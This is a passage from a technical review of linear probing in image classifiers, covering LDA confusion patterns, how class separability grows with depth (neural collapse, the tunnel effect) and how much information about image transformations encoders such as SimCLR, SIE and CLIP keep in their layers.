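Error patterns can differ greatly even when accuracy is similar. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared people with image classifiers on 16 categories of photographs under 12 kinds of distortion. GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19 did not differ significantly from people in accuracy, but their errors were more one-sided. Across all the networks in the main comparison, the rate of mistaking the first category for the second differed from the rate of the reverse error in 54% of category pairs, compared with 71% for people. But among those pairs, the average gap was 14 percentage points for networks and 4 for people. The networks tended to assign many images to a few categories, much like the probe that overuses "plain".

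### Why LDA confuses two labels

The simplest cause is that the group means are close together relative to the spread, since the error for a pair depends on its Mahalanobis distance. In *DirectProbe*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found a similar pattern for word labels in the language model BERT. They sorted pairs of labels by whether the gap between their clusters was small, medium or large. For the roles of prepositions, 54% of pairs had small gaps, and these pairs accounted for 97% of the best classifier's errors. For grammatical relations, pairs with small gaps accounted for 99.97% of errors, but they also made up 86% of all pairs, so that result is weaker evidence. Pairs with large gaps had no errors in any of the five tasks.

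Some tools predict confusions without fitting a probe. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (2019) compares how often each unit is active for two classes and flags the pair if the difference is small. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) marks classes that share many active channels at a given layer. Neither method uses the within-class covariance, so LDA may easily separate a pair they flag.

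LDA also makes mistakes when one group has a different spread from the others. Suppose two equally common groups have means 4 apart on a single unit, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. LDA puts the threshold halfway between the means, which misclassifies 2% of the compact group and 25% of the spread-out one. Quadratic discriminant analysis, which estimates each group's spread separately, changes these error rates to 5% and 21%. In an extreme case, the means are the same and only the spreads differ. Rotating photographs left or right at random could have this effect on a unit that tracks tilt, by raising its activation for some images and lowering it for others. LDA couldn't separate the groups using that unit, but a quadratic rule might.

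Unequal priors move the threshold towards the rarer group. At a Mahalanobis distance of 2, LDA misclassifies 16% of each group if the two are equally common. If one is three times as common, LDA misclassifies 6% of the common group and 33% of the rare one.

A label can also receive many of the errors because its group's mean is central. Suppose blur, rotation and greyscale each move the mean by a Mahalanobis distance of 2 from plain, in directions at right angles to one another. Each altered group is then 2 from plain but 2.8 from the other altered groups, so its misclassified images are mostly labelled "plain". A very diffuse group can also have a central mean if its images vary so much that their average lies in the middle of the other groups.

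If the plain group were central, the probe would also misclassify many plain images as transformed. In the invented matrix, the errors mostly run the other way, with transformed images classified as plain. This pattern could arise if each transformation had no effect on 40% of photographs and a strong effect on the rest. The probe would then classify the unaffected images as plain, but would classify hardly any plain images as transformed.

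### One-way errors are not one-way similarity

In the matrix with the merged pair, the probe labels 500 blurred images as plain but only 400 plain images as blurred. Under LDA, this imbalance has to come from the threshold, the shapes of the groups or competition from other labels. It doesn't show that blurred images resemble plain ones more than plain ones resemble blurred, because the Mahalanobis distance between two means is the same in both directions.

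A simulation in *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) shows how large this effect can be. An observer reported which of two locations contained a signal. Signals were equally common and equally detectable at both locations, but the observer was biased toward reporting location 1. Out of 1,000 signals at each location, the observer reported 422 from location 2 as being at location 1, and only 66 from location 1 as being at location 2.

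*The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) calls the confusion matrix an "asymmetric similarity matrix" but converts it to symmetric distances. For a probe, fitting LDA to the two groups alone and reporting the AUC is better, since the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Small asymmetries may also be noise. Caglar and colleagues count a pair as asymmetric if its two error rates differ by more than a trillionth, so their 71% can include pairs that differ only by chance.

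Empty cells are hard to interpret as well. *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers* (2020) points out that a classifier with no errors has a purely diagonal matrix, which does not show which classes are similar. Two pairs of classes with Mahalanobis distances of 8 and 12 would both have almost no errors in 1,000 images, so the distances are more informative than the counts at an accurate checkpoint.

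### What averaging hides

The 500 blurred images that the probe classified as plain could have come from five folds with 100 each, or from folds with 190, 10, 180, 15 and 105. In the first case, the probe consistently has trouble separating the two labels. In the second, its rule changes from fold to fold, perhaps because there are too few images to estimate S_W. The summed matrix is the same in both cases, and so is an average over 100 repeats of the folds, such as the one Kharyuk and colleagues used. Reporting the spread of each cell across folds shows the difference.

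Other kinds of probe can also give different results each time they are trained. On one task, Zhou and Srikumar found that the same classifier's accuracy varied by as much as 8% between runs. LDA has no random starting point, so its matrix changes only if the data or the folds change.

Pooling plain, blurred, rotated and greyscale photographs in a class probe's matrix has a similar drawback, because their errors may have little in common. When Alsallakh and colleagues converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, GoogLeNet's precision dropped by 60 percentage points for fruits and 67 for dishes. It mostly misclassified pictures of food as other kinds of thing, including tableware, containers and fish. A separate class matrix for each transformation would show such errors.

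A leak between training and test data changes the pattern of errors as well as the accuracy. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) compared LDA confusion matrices for electrical brain recordings with and without a leak caused by repeated stimuli. With the leak, artificial and natural objects looked relatively separable. Removing the leak lowered recall for every category, but by different amounts, so subtracting the same amount from each category's recall would not have corrected the matrix.

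### The confusions in AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18

Kharyuk and colleagues describe several confusions that all three networks share, mainly for the Shapley values. LDA classified the sensitivity maps of single units by variable, so if it confuses hue with saturation, those two variables have similar maps. Unequal priors can't explain the confusions, because each unit contributes one map per variable. The variables also can't be identical by construction, because LDA separated all of them well at the first checkpoint.

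LDA often confuses changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue with one another. Their effects on the pixels overlap. A factor of 1 leaves the picture unchanged for brightness, contrast and saturation, and very low contrast removes the colour as well. Kharyuk and colleagues note that greyscale is the limit of desaturation, but the two are in separate sets, so LDA could not confuse them. They would rarely coincide anyway, because the saturation factor was drawn uniformly from 0.01 to 3.5, so about 72% of the draws made the colours stronger.

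It is less clear whether the networks merge the colour changes. If they merged hue and saturation, the correlation between units' sensitivities to the two should rise with depth. Instead, it drops quickly, to zero or to the level shared by the other variables. The layer may therefore distinguish hue from saturation by which units respond, and LDA could not use this because it was given one unit's map at a time. However, the masking experiment is evidence for merging, since masks for hue and saturation had effects that were hard to tell apart. A probe on whole activation vectors would be a better test.

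LDA also confuses the class with the partition. Both variables determine which photograph enters the network, while the augmentations change a photograph already chosen. That alone could make the maps for class and partition alike, even if the network doesn't treat membership of the training set like an object category. One could check this by dividing the validation photographs into two random halves and using the half as a dummy variable. If LDA confuses the dummy with the class just as often, the confusion is not evidence that the network remembers the training images.

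The probe confuses the order of the augmentations with most of the augmentations, in both directions. This could partly be a product of the measure, because order acts mainly through interactions and Shapley values divide each interaction among the variables involved. The map for order therefore contains part of the pattern of other variables. But this doesn't explain the confusion with greyscale. Converting to greyscale and then blurring gives practically the same picture as blurring first, so order and greyscale should barely interact.

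Weak responses may better explain why LDA confuses order with other variables. Order has low Shapley values, and a unit that does not respond to colour has a nearly blank map for greyscale. Blank maps look alike whatever their label. LDA is less likely to confuse order with rolling, flips or rotation, which fits this explanation because rolling had some of the most recognisable maps, as did flips and rotation with Shapley values. Repeating LDA without the weakest units would show whether the confusions with order come from blank maps.

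Finally, LDA confuses erasing with Gaussian blur, greyscale and sharpening, and it confuses those three with one another. Blur and sharpening change the same property in opposite directions, which a map of variances can't distinguish. Kharyuk and colleagues also found little sensitivity to sharpening in the convolutional layers, so blank maps could also explain the confusions that involve sharpening. Erasing removes a patch and greyscale removes colour, so the two operations hardly overlap. If their maps become similar in deeper layers, the layers themselves or the small size of the maps are more likely causes than overlap in the pixels.

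With Sobol indices, the errors became nearly uniform at an earlier checkpoint. Uniform errors could come from a general loss of detail in the maps, so they are weak evidence that a network merges any particular pair of variables.

### Following one pair from the pixels to the output

To find out why a probe confuses two transformations, an experimenter can first compare the pixels of the two versions of each photograph. If the pixels are identical, no layer can separate them. For example, Gaussian blur is nearly invisible at the smallest widths that Kharyuk and colleagues used, and about a tenth of the widths they drew were below 0.3 pixels.

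Running LDA on the raw pixels is a poor substitute for this comparison. Blurring hardly changes the average value of any pixel across many photographs, so the plain and blurred groups have almost the same mean. LDA's accuracy may therefore be near chance even when anyone can see the blur. LDA does better when its inputs are squared differences between neighbouring pixels, because blurring reduces them.

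*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) introduced the confusion difference matrix to compare people with a network. It is calculated by subtracting one confusion matrix from another, cell by cell. The same subtraction shows which confusions grew between two checkpoints, if the images, folds and number of activations are the same.

Counts alone can still mislead, because a general loss of separation affects close pairs first. Mahalanobis distances make it easier to tell a general loss from a merger of one pair. In this invented example, the percentages are the errors for a choice between the two labels:

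| | Plain and blurred | Plain and rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 2 | distance 3, error 7% | distance 4, error 2% |
| Checkpoint 3, all pairs weaker | distance 1.5, error 23% | distance 2, error 16% |
| Checkpoint 3, only blur affected | distance 0.5, error 40% | distance 4, error 2% |

Both versions of checkpoint 3 have an average error of about 20%. In the first, every distance has halved, which could happen if the probe had too few images to estimate S_W at that checkpoint. In the second, the distance for rotation is unchanged, so a general problem with the probe is unlikely to be the cause.

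A pair that merges late is therefore more informative than a fall in overall accuracy. Its separation at checkpoint 2 shows that the images differ and that LDA can detect the difference. The stable distance for rotation shows that the probe still works at checkpoint 3. Most likely, then, the layer between the checkpoints changed how the activations represent blur. The means may have moved together, the within-class spread may have grown along the line between them, or the difference may have taken a form that LDA cannot use. Comparing the means and S_W at the two checkpoints, and then trying a quadratic probe, helps distinguish these cases.

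The experimenter should choose the pair before looking at the matrices. Four labels make six pairs, which gives 24 distances across four checkpoints, so one of them may well change noticeably by chance. An experimenter who did not choose the pair in advance has to correct the test for all the pairs and checkpoints, or confirm the merger on a new set of photographs.

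## At what depth do class labels become separable?

In most image classifiers, a linear probe can read the class more accurately from each layer than from the one before. Alain and Bengio showed this in a ResNet-50 already trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The network has 16 blocks, each with a few layers and a shortcut around them. Alain and Bengio averaged each feature map into one number and fitted a probe after every block. The probe misclassified 99% of the validation photographs at the input, about as many as a random guess would, and 31% after the last block.

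| Position | Numbers per photograph | Probe error, from first block to last |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

The error rose only once, from 76% to 77% between blocks 7 and 8. Deeper probes received more numbers, while the input probe had only the average red, green and blue of each photograph. This difference could lower the error by itself, but it can't explain most of the improvement. The number of activations is constant within each row of the table, and the error still falls within every row that has more than one block. These falls add up to 53 of the 68 percentage points.

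Class labels can become easier to separate with depth even before a network is trained. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for MNIST handwritten digits while its weights were still random, and the test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The largest drop came at the first ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After training, the error fell at every probe except one, which came directly after a linear step.

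### Why the gains come from the nonlinear step

Each layer first applies an affine map, which means that it forms weighted sums and adds constants. Suppose this map is

h′ = Ah + c

where A has an inverse, and that a probe on h uses the weights w. A probe on h′ with the weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw computes

w′ · h′ = w · h + w′ · c

The last term is the same for every image, so the new probe can cancel it with its own constant and give every image its old score. If the classes were linearly separable before the map, they still are, and the reverse is also true. LDA's Mahalanobis distance does not change either. The map turns δ into Aδ and S_W into A S_W Aᵀ, and the factors of A cancel:

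(Aδ) · (A S_W Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Aδ) = δ · S_W⁻¹ δ

The linear step of a layer with more units than input dimensions also preserves separability, as long as it maps different inputs to different outputs. If it merges inputs, it can destroy separability but can't create it. Any gain in exact linear separability must therefore come from the nonlinear step.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, measure this gain for one class at a time. They look for a flat boundary that keeps every image of the class on one side and lets in as few other images as possible. The score is

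s = 1 − (other images let in) / (images in the class)

A score of 1 means that the boundary separates the class perfectly.

For example, suppose one activation x has the values −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 for five dogs and −0.5 and 0.5 for two cats. Any threshold that keeps all the dogs on one side also puts both cats on that side, so s = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Adding an affine layer with two units, x and −x, leaves s at 0.6, because every weighted sum of these is still a multiple of x. After a ReLU, however, the two units sum to the absolute value of x. This is at least 2 for every dog and 0.5 for both cats, so a threshold of 1 separates them and s rises to 1.

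The score depends on which class must lie entirely on one side of the boundary. Before the ReLU, any boundary that puts both cats on one side also puts at least two dogs there, so the cats score 0. A nonlinear step can also remove information needed to separate the classes. If the layer had only the unit x, the ReLU would map two dogs and one cat to zero, and no later layer could separate them.

Wei and colleagues tested this in a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch by a vector. Each block exchanges information between patches, then passes each vector through a small feedforward network that widens it with an affine map, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it again. The researchers trained the transformer on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet and searched for a boundary that perfectly separated each class from all the others.

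In the first block of the trained network, a search for perfect boundaries found them for 7 classes before the nonlinear function and 177 after it. From the third block onwards, it found them for 177 classes both before and after. In the first block of the untrained network, it found none before the function and about 65 after it, so random weights were enough for many classes. These counts are minimums, since the search can miss a boundary that exists, and they cover only training images.

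### Measuring the spread instead of the errors

Probe accuracy stops being useful when it nears 100%, so some researchers track the within-class covariance S_W and the between-class scatter S_B across layers.

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, use

D = Tr(S_W S_B⁺)

where S_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S_B and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. They call D the separation fuzziness. It is large when images are widely spread around their class means compared with the distances between those means. In fully trained networks, they found that every layer multiplies D by roughly the same factor ρ, so that after l layers

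D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0

In nine networks of 4, 8 or 20 layers trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1. In one 20-layer network, each layer multiplied D by a factor ρ of about 0.818, which halves D about every three and a half layers. Over 19 layers, that would reduce D to about 2% of its value for the raw pictures.

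The pattern develops during training. In an untrained network, D may rise with depth. Early in training the first layers reduce D fastest, and the later layers then catch up. In one 20-layer network, the regular pattern started to appear after 100 passes through the training images. He and Su found the pattern only with batch normalisation, which puts the activations in each layer on a common scale. In networks with shortcuts, it holds from block to block but not from layer to layer, and it doesn't seem to hold for the language model BERT.

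D is not the quantity that LDA optimises. For two equally common groups, it equals

D = 4 × (within-class variance along the line between the means) / (distance between the means)²

This describes a mean-difference probe, whereas LDA can choose a better direction. In the earlier example with two correlated units, an invertible linear layer that removed the correlation and equalised the variances would lower D from 4 to 0.76 and the mean-difference probe's error from 31% to 13%, but LDA's error would stay at 13%. This example shows that a linear transformation can change D a lot, although He and Su state that such transformations leave it roughly unchanged. A fall in D is therefore weaker evidence of better linear separability than a rise in LDA's held-out accuracy.

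### Images gathering around their class means

Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of this separation in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It appears in a network's last hidden layer when training continues after the network classifies all its training images correctly. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) lists its four parts:

- The spread of images around their class mean vanishes.
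- The class means become equally far from the overall mean and equally spaced in angle. With ten classes, any two of them are about 96 degrees apart as seen from the overall mean.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean.

For LDA this is an ideal case, because a nearest-mean probe, LDA and the network's own output layer all give the same answers.

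In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) looked for weaker versions of neural collapse in earlier layers. They trained a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18 on five image datasets and measured the training images at each layer. The within-class spread, relative to the scatter of the class means, fell through the early layers and then levelled off. The angles between class means kept improving through the whole network.

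The levelling-off seems to conflict with He and Su's constant factor, especially since Parker and colleagues measured D divided by the number of classes. The choice of scale may explain part of the conflict. With ρ = 0.818, the first 10 of 19 layers would produce almost 90% of the total fall in D, so on a linear scale, a constant factor also looks like a steep drop followed by a plateau.

Parker and colleagues also classified each training image by the nearest class mean at every layer and compared the result with the network's final prediction. The two matched completely before the end of the network for handwritten digits and house numbers, but only in the final layers for CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. Training also did not clearly reduce within-class spread in the CIFAR-100 networks, an exception to the main trend.

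### How training the output separates earlier layers

The loss depends only on the network's output, but training adjusts every layer's weights according to how they affect that output. If an early layer separates the classes, the later layers need to separate them less, so training can lower the loss by changing either the early layer or the later ones.

Engineers often add a penalty on squared weights to the loss, and this penalty is smaller when the layers share the separation of classes evenly. Suppose four linear layers together have to stretch the difference between two classes by a factor of 16. If each layer doubles the difference, the squared factors add up to 4 × 2² = 16. If one layer stretches it by 16 and the others leave it unchanged, the squared factors add up to 16² + 3 = 259.

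*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proved a result of this kind for networks made only of linear layers. The proof assumes that training has found small, balanced weights and that the input vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Under these assumptions, each layer shrinks the within-class spread, relative to the scatter of the means, by a similar factor, and the angles between class means widen in roughly equal steps. This is compatible with the rule about affine maps, because the classes were already linearly separable at the input and the layers only tighten the groups.

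The size of the factor depends on the shape of the network. For linear networks with L hidden layers of N units each, Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derived a factor of about 1 − r/N per layer, where r depends mainly on the data and on L/N. All the layers together multiply the ratio of within-class to between-class variance by about

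exp(−rL/N)

A network with 16 layers of 256 units should therefore compress its classes about as much as one with 32 layers of 512. The derivation requires perfectly symmetrical classes. In linear networks trained on sampled data, the first layers reduced the ratio more slowly than the formula implies, but the later layers followed it.

Layers in nonlinear networks often contribute unequally to class separation. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, trained networks on MNIST while varying the strength of the nonlinearity and the amount of randomness in training. With strong nonlinearity and little randomness, the deep layers did most of the separating. Extra randomness, such as switching off random units or using smaller batches of images, increased the early layers' share, and with enough randomness the early layers contributed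 more than the deep ones.

They compare the network to a row of blocks joined by springs and pulled from one end, where each spring's stretch represents how much a layer separates the classes. Without friction, every spring stretches equally. Friction holds back the blocks far from the pull, so the springs near it stretch most, and shaking the row lets the others catch up. Test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed equally to the separation. Adding randomness, the equivalent of shaking, to a network whose deep layers did most of the separating made the contributions more equal and improved test accuracy, although randomness can also reduce overfitting in other ways.

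In a vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the classes became separable late. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-III*, found that probe accuracy rose faster after about the tenth of the model's 12 blocks. The ratio of between-class to within-class variance was similar across most middle blocks and far higher in the last two. They used 1,000 validation images, about ten per class, so the estimates for single blocks are probably noisy.

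### Where the rise stops

A class can also become easy to read long before the output. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained three kinds of network on small photographs and found the first layer where a linear probe came close to the network's final accuracy:

| Network | Images | Layer reaching 95% of final accuracy | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
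| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

The remaining layers are called the tunnel. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, a slightly stricter threshold moves the start of the tunnel by nine layers, so the boundary is not always sharp.

Adding layers to the fully connected network made the tunnel longer but did not change where it began. The tunnel began later when there were more classes: ResNet-34 reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 9 when trained on three classes of CINIC-10, and at layer 17 when trained on all ten. The number of images mattered less, since the tunnel in VGG-19 began at layer 7 for both CIFAR-10 and the much larger CINIC-10.

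The tunnel still changes the activations. In VGG-19, it moved images' activations closer to their class means and moved the means apart. The activations of CIFAR-10 images came to vary in only about ten main directions, close to the nine that LDA needs for ten classes. The hybrid networks that Wang and colleagues trained behaved similarly. Three layers with ReLUs were enough to make the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly separable, and the five purely linear layers that followed compressed the activations.

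This compression makes other images harder to classify. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes to distinguish ten classes from CIFAR-100. The probes' accuracy fell inside the tunnel, and in most experiments it was highest at the last layer before the tunnel. But the network itself still needs the tunnel's layers, since its accuracy dropped sharply when Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their initial weights.

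### Which part of which layer

Middle layers can also be the best layers to probe in vision transformers. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed a vision transformer with 86 million weights, trained on ImageNet, using 11 other image datasets. The less a dataset resembled ImageNet, the worse the final layers did compared with the middle ones. After they trained the network further on one of these datasets, its final layers were best for that dataset.

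They also fitted probes at eight points inside every block. These are the best accuracies over all blocks, in percent, for four of those points:

| Images | Before the feedforward network | After widening | After the nonlinear function | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| Flowers | 96.6 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10 with motion blur | 67.8 | 66.8 | 71.2 | 60.9 |
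| Sketches | 33.1 | 31.1 | 34.9 | 28.5 |

Widening changes accuracy little, as expected for an affine map that merges no inputs. The nonlinear function changes accuracy more, but improves it only for the blurred photographs and the sketches. For CIFAR-10 and the flowers, accuracy recovers after the narrowing step, even though a linear map can't improve exact separability. Accuracy is probably lower before narrowing because the vector is four times as wide, so the probe has four times as many weights to estimate from the same images.

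A larger study complicates the advice to use middle layers. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted nearly 90,000 probes to 15 vision models on 18 sets of images. The output of the nonlinear function was the best place to probe in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and image set, compared with 5.9% for the block's output, the usual choice. The best place was most often in the last block. In the smaller study, by contrast, the accuracy of probes on the nonlinear function's output fell sharply in the final blocks when the images were unfamiliar. Some of the difference may arise because the smaller study probed a single summary vector, while the larger one averaged over all the patches.

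Probing the nonlinear function in the last block beat probing that block's output in 63.7% of the combinations. For an ordinary transformer with 307 million weights, the average gain was 2.3 percentage points. Choosing the best place to probe for each image dataset gave a gain of 4.4 points, but this is an upper limit because the researchers made that choice using test accuracy.

They also fitted probes to clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on copies with five kinds of corruption, including motion blur, at three strengths. As the corruption grew stronger, the layer where the probes worked best came earlier in the network. Because the probes were fitted only to clean photographs, the corruption may have moved the boundaries between classes in the deep layers without making the classes harder to separate.

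## How much information about the transformation do deep layers keep?

In most image classifiers, class labels become easier to decode with depth, but information about input transformations follows no single pattern. Many deep layers keep enough of it for a probe to identify the transformation accurately, even when the training objective favors invariance to it. Most of the evidence comes from a single layer near the output, and only a few studies measure how this information changes from layer to layer.

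### What SimCLR's projection head removes

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a way of training an image network without class labels. Each photograph goes through the network twice, with a different random crop, colour change and blur each time. The loss is low when the two outputs are alike and differ from the outputs for other photographs. It therefore directly rewards invariance to these changes, which an ordinary classifier's loss does not.

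SimCLR compares the outputs only after they have passed through a small extra network, the projection head. Engineers discard the head after training and use the layer before it. To find out what the head removes, Chen and colleagues added rotation, noise and an edge filter to the training transformations. They then trained probes on the 2,048 numbers before the head and the 2,048 numbers after it:

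| Task | Chance | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Plain or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Plain or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Detection of rotation dropped almost to chance, but greyscale remained easy to detect even though SimCLR's usual colour changes include it. So a loss that rewards invariance to a transformation doesn't guarantee that invariance, even at the output where the loss applies.

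These probes were small nonlinear networks, so the table doesn't measure linear decodability. A linear probe might have scored well below 67.6% for rotation before the head. A nonlinear probe can also use patterns that no weighted sum picks up, so its failure after the head is stronger evidence of lost information than a linear probe's failure would be.

Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, give a theoretical reason for the difference. They analyse a network with two linear layers, the second of which is the head. Each input is a list of independent features, and the augmentation randomises the sign of feature i with probability α_i. If the network keeps feature i at all, its weight after l layers is

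γ_i^l, with γ_i = √( (1 − α_i) φ_i / (φ_i² + σ²) )

where φ_i is the size of the feature and σ² is the variance of the noise that the augmentation adds. Take two features of equal size, one that the augmentation never randomises and one that it randomises 99% of the time. The second has a tenth of the first one's weight before the head and a hundredth after it.

LDA can undo this kind of rescaling if it has enough data, so the linear case doesn't explain a drop to chance accuracy. But Xue and colleagues also show that in a nonlinear network, the layer before the head can contain features that are completely absent after the head.

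### Training a network to keep rotation

In *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023) measured how much information about rotation a network's activations keep. They rendered about 52,000 three-dimensional objects from 55 classes, 50 times each, with random poses and lighting. Their probe, also a nonlinear network, received the activations for two views of an object and predicted the rotation between them. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

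A SimCLR network trained to match different poses of the same object had an R² of 0.50 before the projection head and 0.23 after it. Another SimCLR network was trained only on pairs in the same pose, so its loss did not encourage invariance to rotation. Its R² before the head was 0.54, only slightly higher than the first network's. The comparison is rough because the two networks also used different image augmentations, but it suggests that training for invariance to rotation mostly affected the head.

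Garrido and colleagues then designed SIE to keep information about rotation. It splits the 512 activations before the head into two halves. The loss for the invariant half is low when two views of an object give the same output. For the equivariant half, a second network takes the rotation between the views and produces a linear map, which should turn the output for one view into the output for the other. This map corresponds to M_g in Lenc and Vedaldi's definition of equivariance. Earlier methods had supplied the rotation as an extra input to a fixed map, but training set the weights on that input to zero.

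| Activations | Class accuracy | Rotation R² |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 86.7% | 0.50 |
| VICReg, the method that SIE extends | 84.7% | 0.41 |
| SIE, both halves | 82.9% | 0.73 |
| SIE, invariant half | 82.1% | 0.23 |
| SIE, equivariant half | 80.3% | 0.73 |

SIE keeps nearly as much rotation information as a network trained only to predict rotation, which scored 0.76. With a linear probe, the equivariant half is only two points worse than the invariant half at predicting the class. Garrido and colleagues suggest that predicting how a large rotation changes a view requires knowing what kind of object it is. A layer can therefore encode both class and rotation without one displacing the other, although SIE's class accuracy is about two points lower than VICReg's.

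### Thirty transformations in six encoders

Engineers use many image networks as encoders, keeping the weights fixed and taking the activations of a late layer, the embedding, as a general description of the image. In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) tested six encoders on ImageNet photographs with 30 transformations, including blur, noise, cropping, colour shifts, overlaid icons and painting styles. Their probes, most of which had one hidden layer, chose among the 30 transformations and a 31st label, "plain", so random guessing would be right 3.2% of the time.

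They also tested whether a probe could recognise the category of a transformation it had not seen before. They grouped the transformations into nine categories plus "plain", so chance accuracy was 10%, and trained the probe without some of the painting styles and types of noise.

| Encoder | Training task | All 31 labels | New noise | New styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | Fill in hidden patches, remove noise and match altered copies | 98.3% | 86.3% | 49.3% |
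| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 97.7% | 94.7% | 28.9% |
| ALIGN | Match images to captions | 96.7% | 85.7% | 69.6% |
| CLIP | Match images to captions | 96.5% | 76.6% | 86.2% |
| Supervised | Name the class | 94.1% | 61.1% | 41.9% |
| SimCLR | Match altered copies | 93.1% | 59.6% | 54.3% |

All six encoders scored above 93% with the 31 labels, but they differed widely on new styles, probably because captions often mention whether a picture is a painting or a sketch, while filling in patches depends more on texture and noise. A probe trained on MAE often labelled pictures in a new style as plain or filtered. High accuracy on familiar transformations therefore doesn't show that an encoder represents "style" as a general property.

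The errors of SimCLR's probe partly matched the transformations used in SimCLR's training. The probe labelled 45% of photographs with one hue shift as plain, and it also did poorly on brightness and saturation. But it detected Gaussian blur about as well as the other encoders' probes, even though SimCLR's training includes blur.

Rashtchian and colleagues fitted linear probes to SimCLR too. These were 88.2% accurate before the projection head and 72.2% after it, compared with 93.6% and 82.8% for very wide nonlinear probes. Most of the transformations were therefore linearly decodable, and the head made them harder to decode without removing them. This SimCLR network had 1,024 dimensions before the head and 128 after it, so the smaller layer may explain some of the drop. Its head also kept far more information about the transformations than the one Chen and colleagues tested, perhaps because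 its training did not use most of the 30 transformations.

### Traces of compression and cameras

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that are often invisible, whereas Rashtchian and colleagues chose transformations that people can see. They fitted linear classifiers to the embeddings of 47 encoders. The classifiers had to distinguish six JPEG compression settings, three levels of sharpening, three image sizes and, for resized images, four methods of filling in the new pixels.

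The best encoders trained on images and captions exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet for compression, sharpening and size, compared with chance levels of 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. Some supervised encoders came close to the best of these. Self-supervised encoders such as DINO, which learn by matching altered views of the same image, generally did worst. The resizing method was the hardest to identify for every type of encoder, but the best encoders still scored well above the chance level of 25%.

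Cameras are harder to study because people use different cameras for different subjects, so a classifier might recognise a bird and predict a camera that birdwatchers like. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs with camera details from Flickr and kept each photographer's pictures on one side of the split. They also covered the central 95% of every image, leaving a thin frame that showed too little for the encoders to recognise objects.

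A linear classifier chose the right manufacturer out of nine from the frame alone more than 20% of the time for every encoder trained on captions, and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance. Accuracy was higher without the mask. Ramos and colleagues take this as a sign that the content of a picture helps identify the camera, but removing the mask also reveals many more pixels that carry the camera's trace. The masked test is therefore good evidence that the trace exists, but it probably underestimates the trace's strength.

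### When the trace changes the predicted class

Ramos and colleagues next tested whether these traces interfere with recognising the object. They predicted each test image's class from the training images with the most similar embeddings, in two arrangements. In the first, training images of the correct class had the same compression setting as the test image, and all other images had a different one. In the second, only the wrong classes shared the test image's setting. If compression had no effect on similarity, accuracy would be the same in both arrangements.

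Accuracy differed between conditions for many encoders. JPEG compression caused the largest gap, followed by sharpening and resizing, and encoders trained on captions were the most affected. When compression settings were random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images had the same setting. The interference becomes serious when compression is correlated with class, and an ordinary robustness test would miss this.

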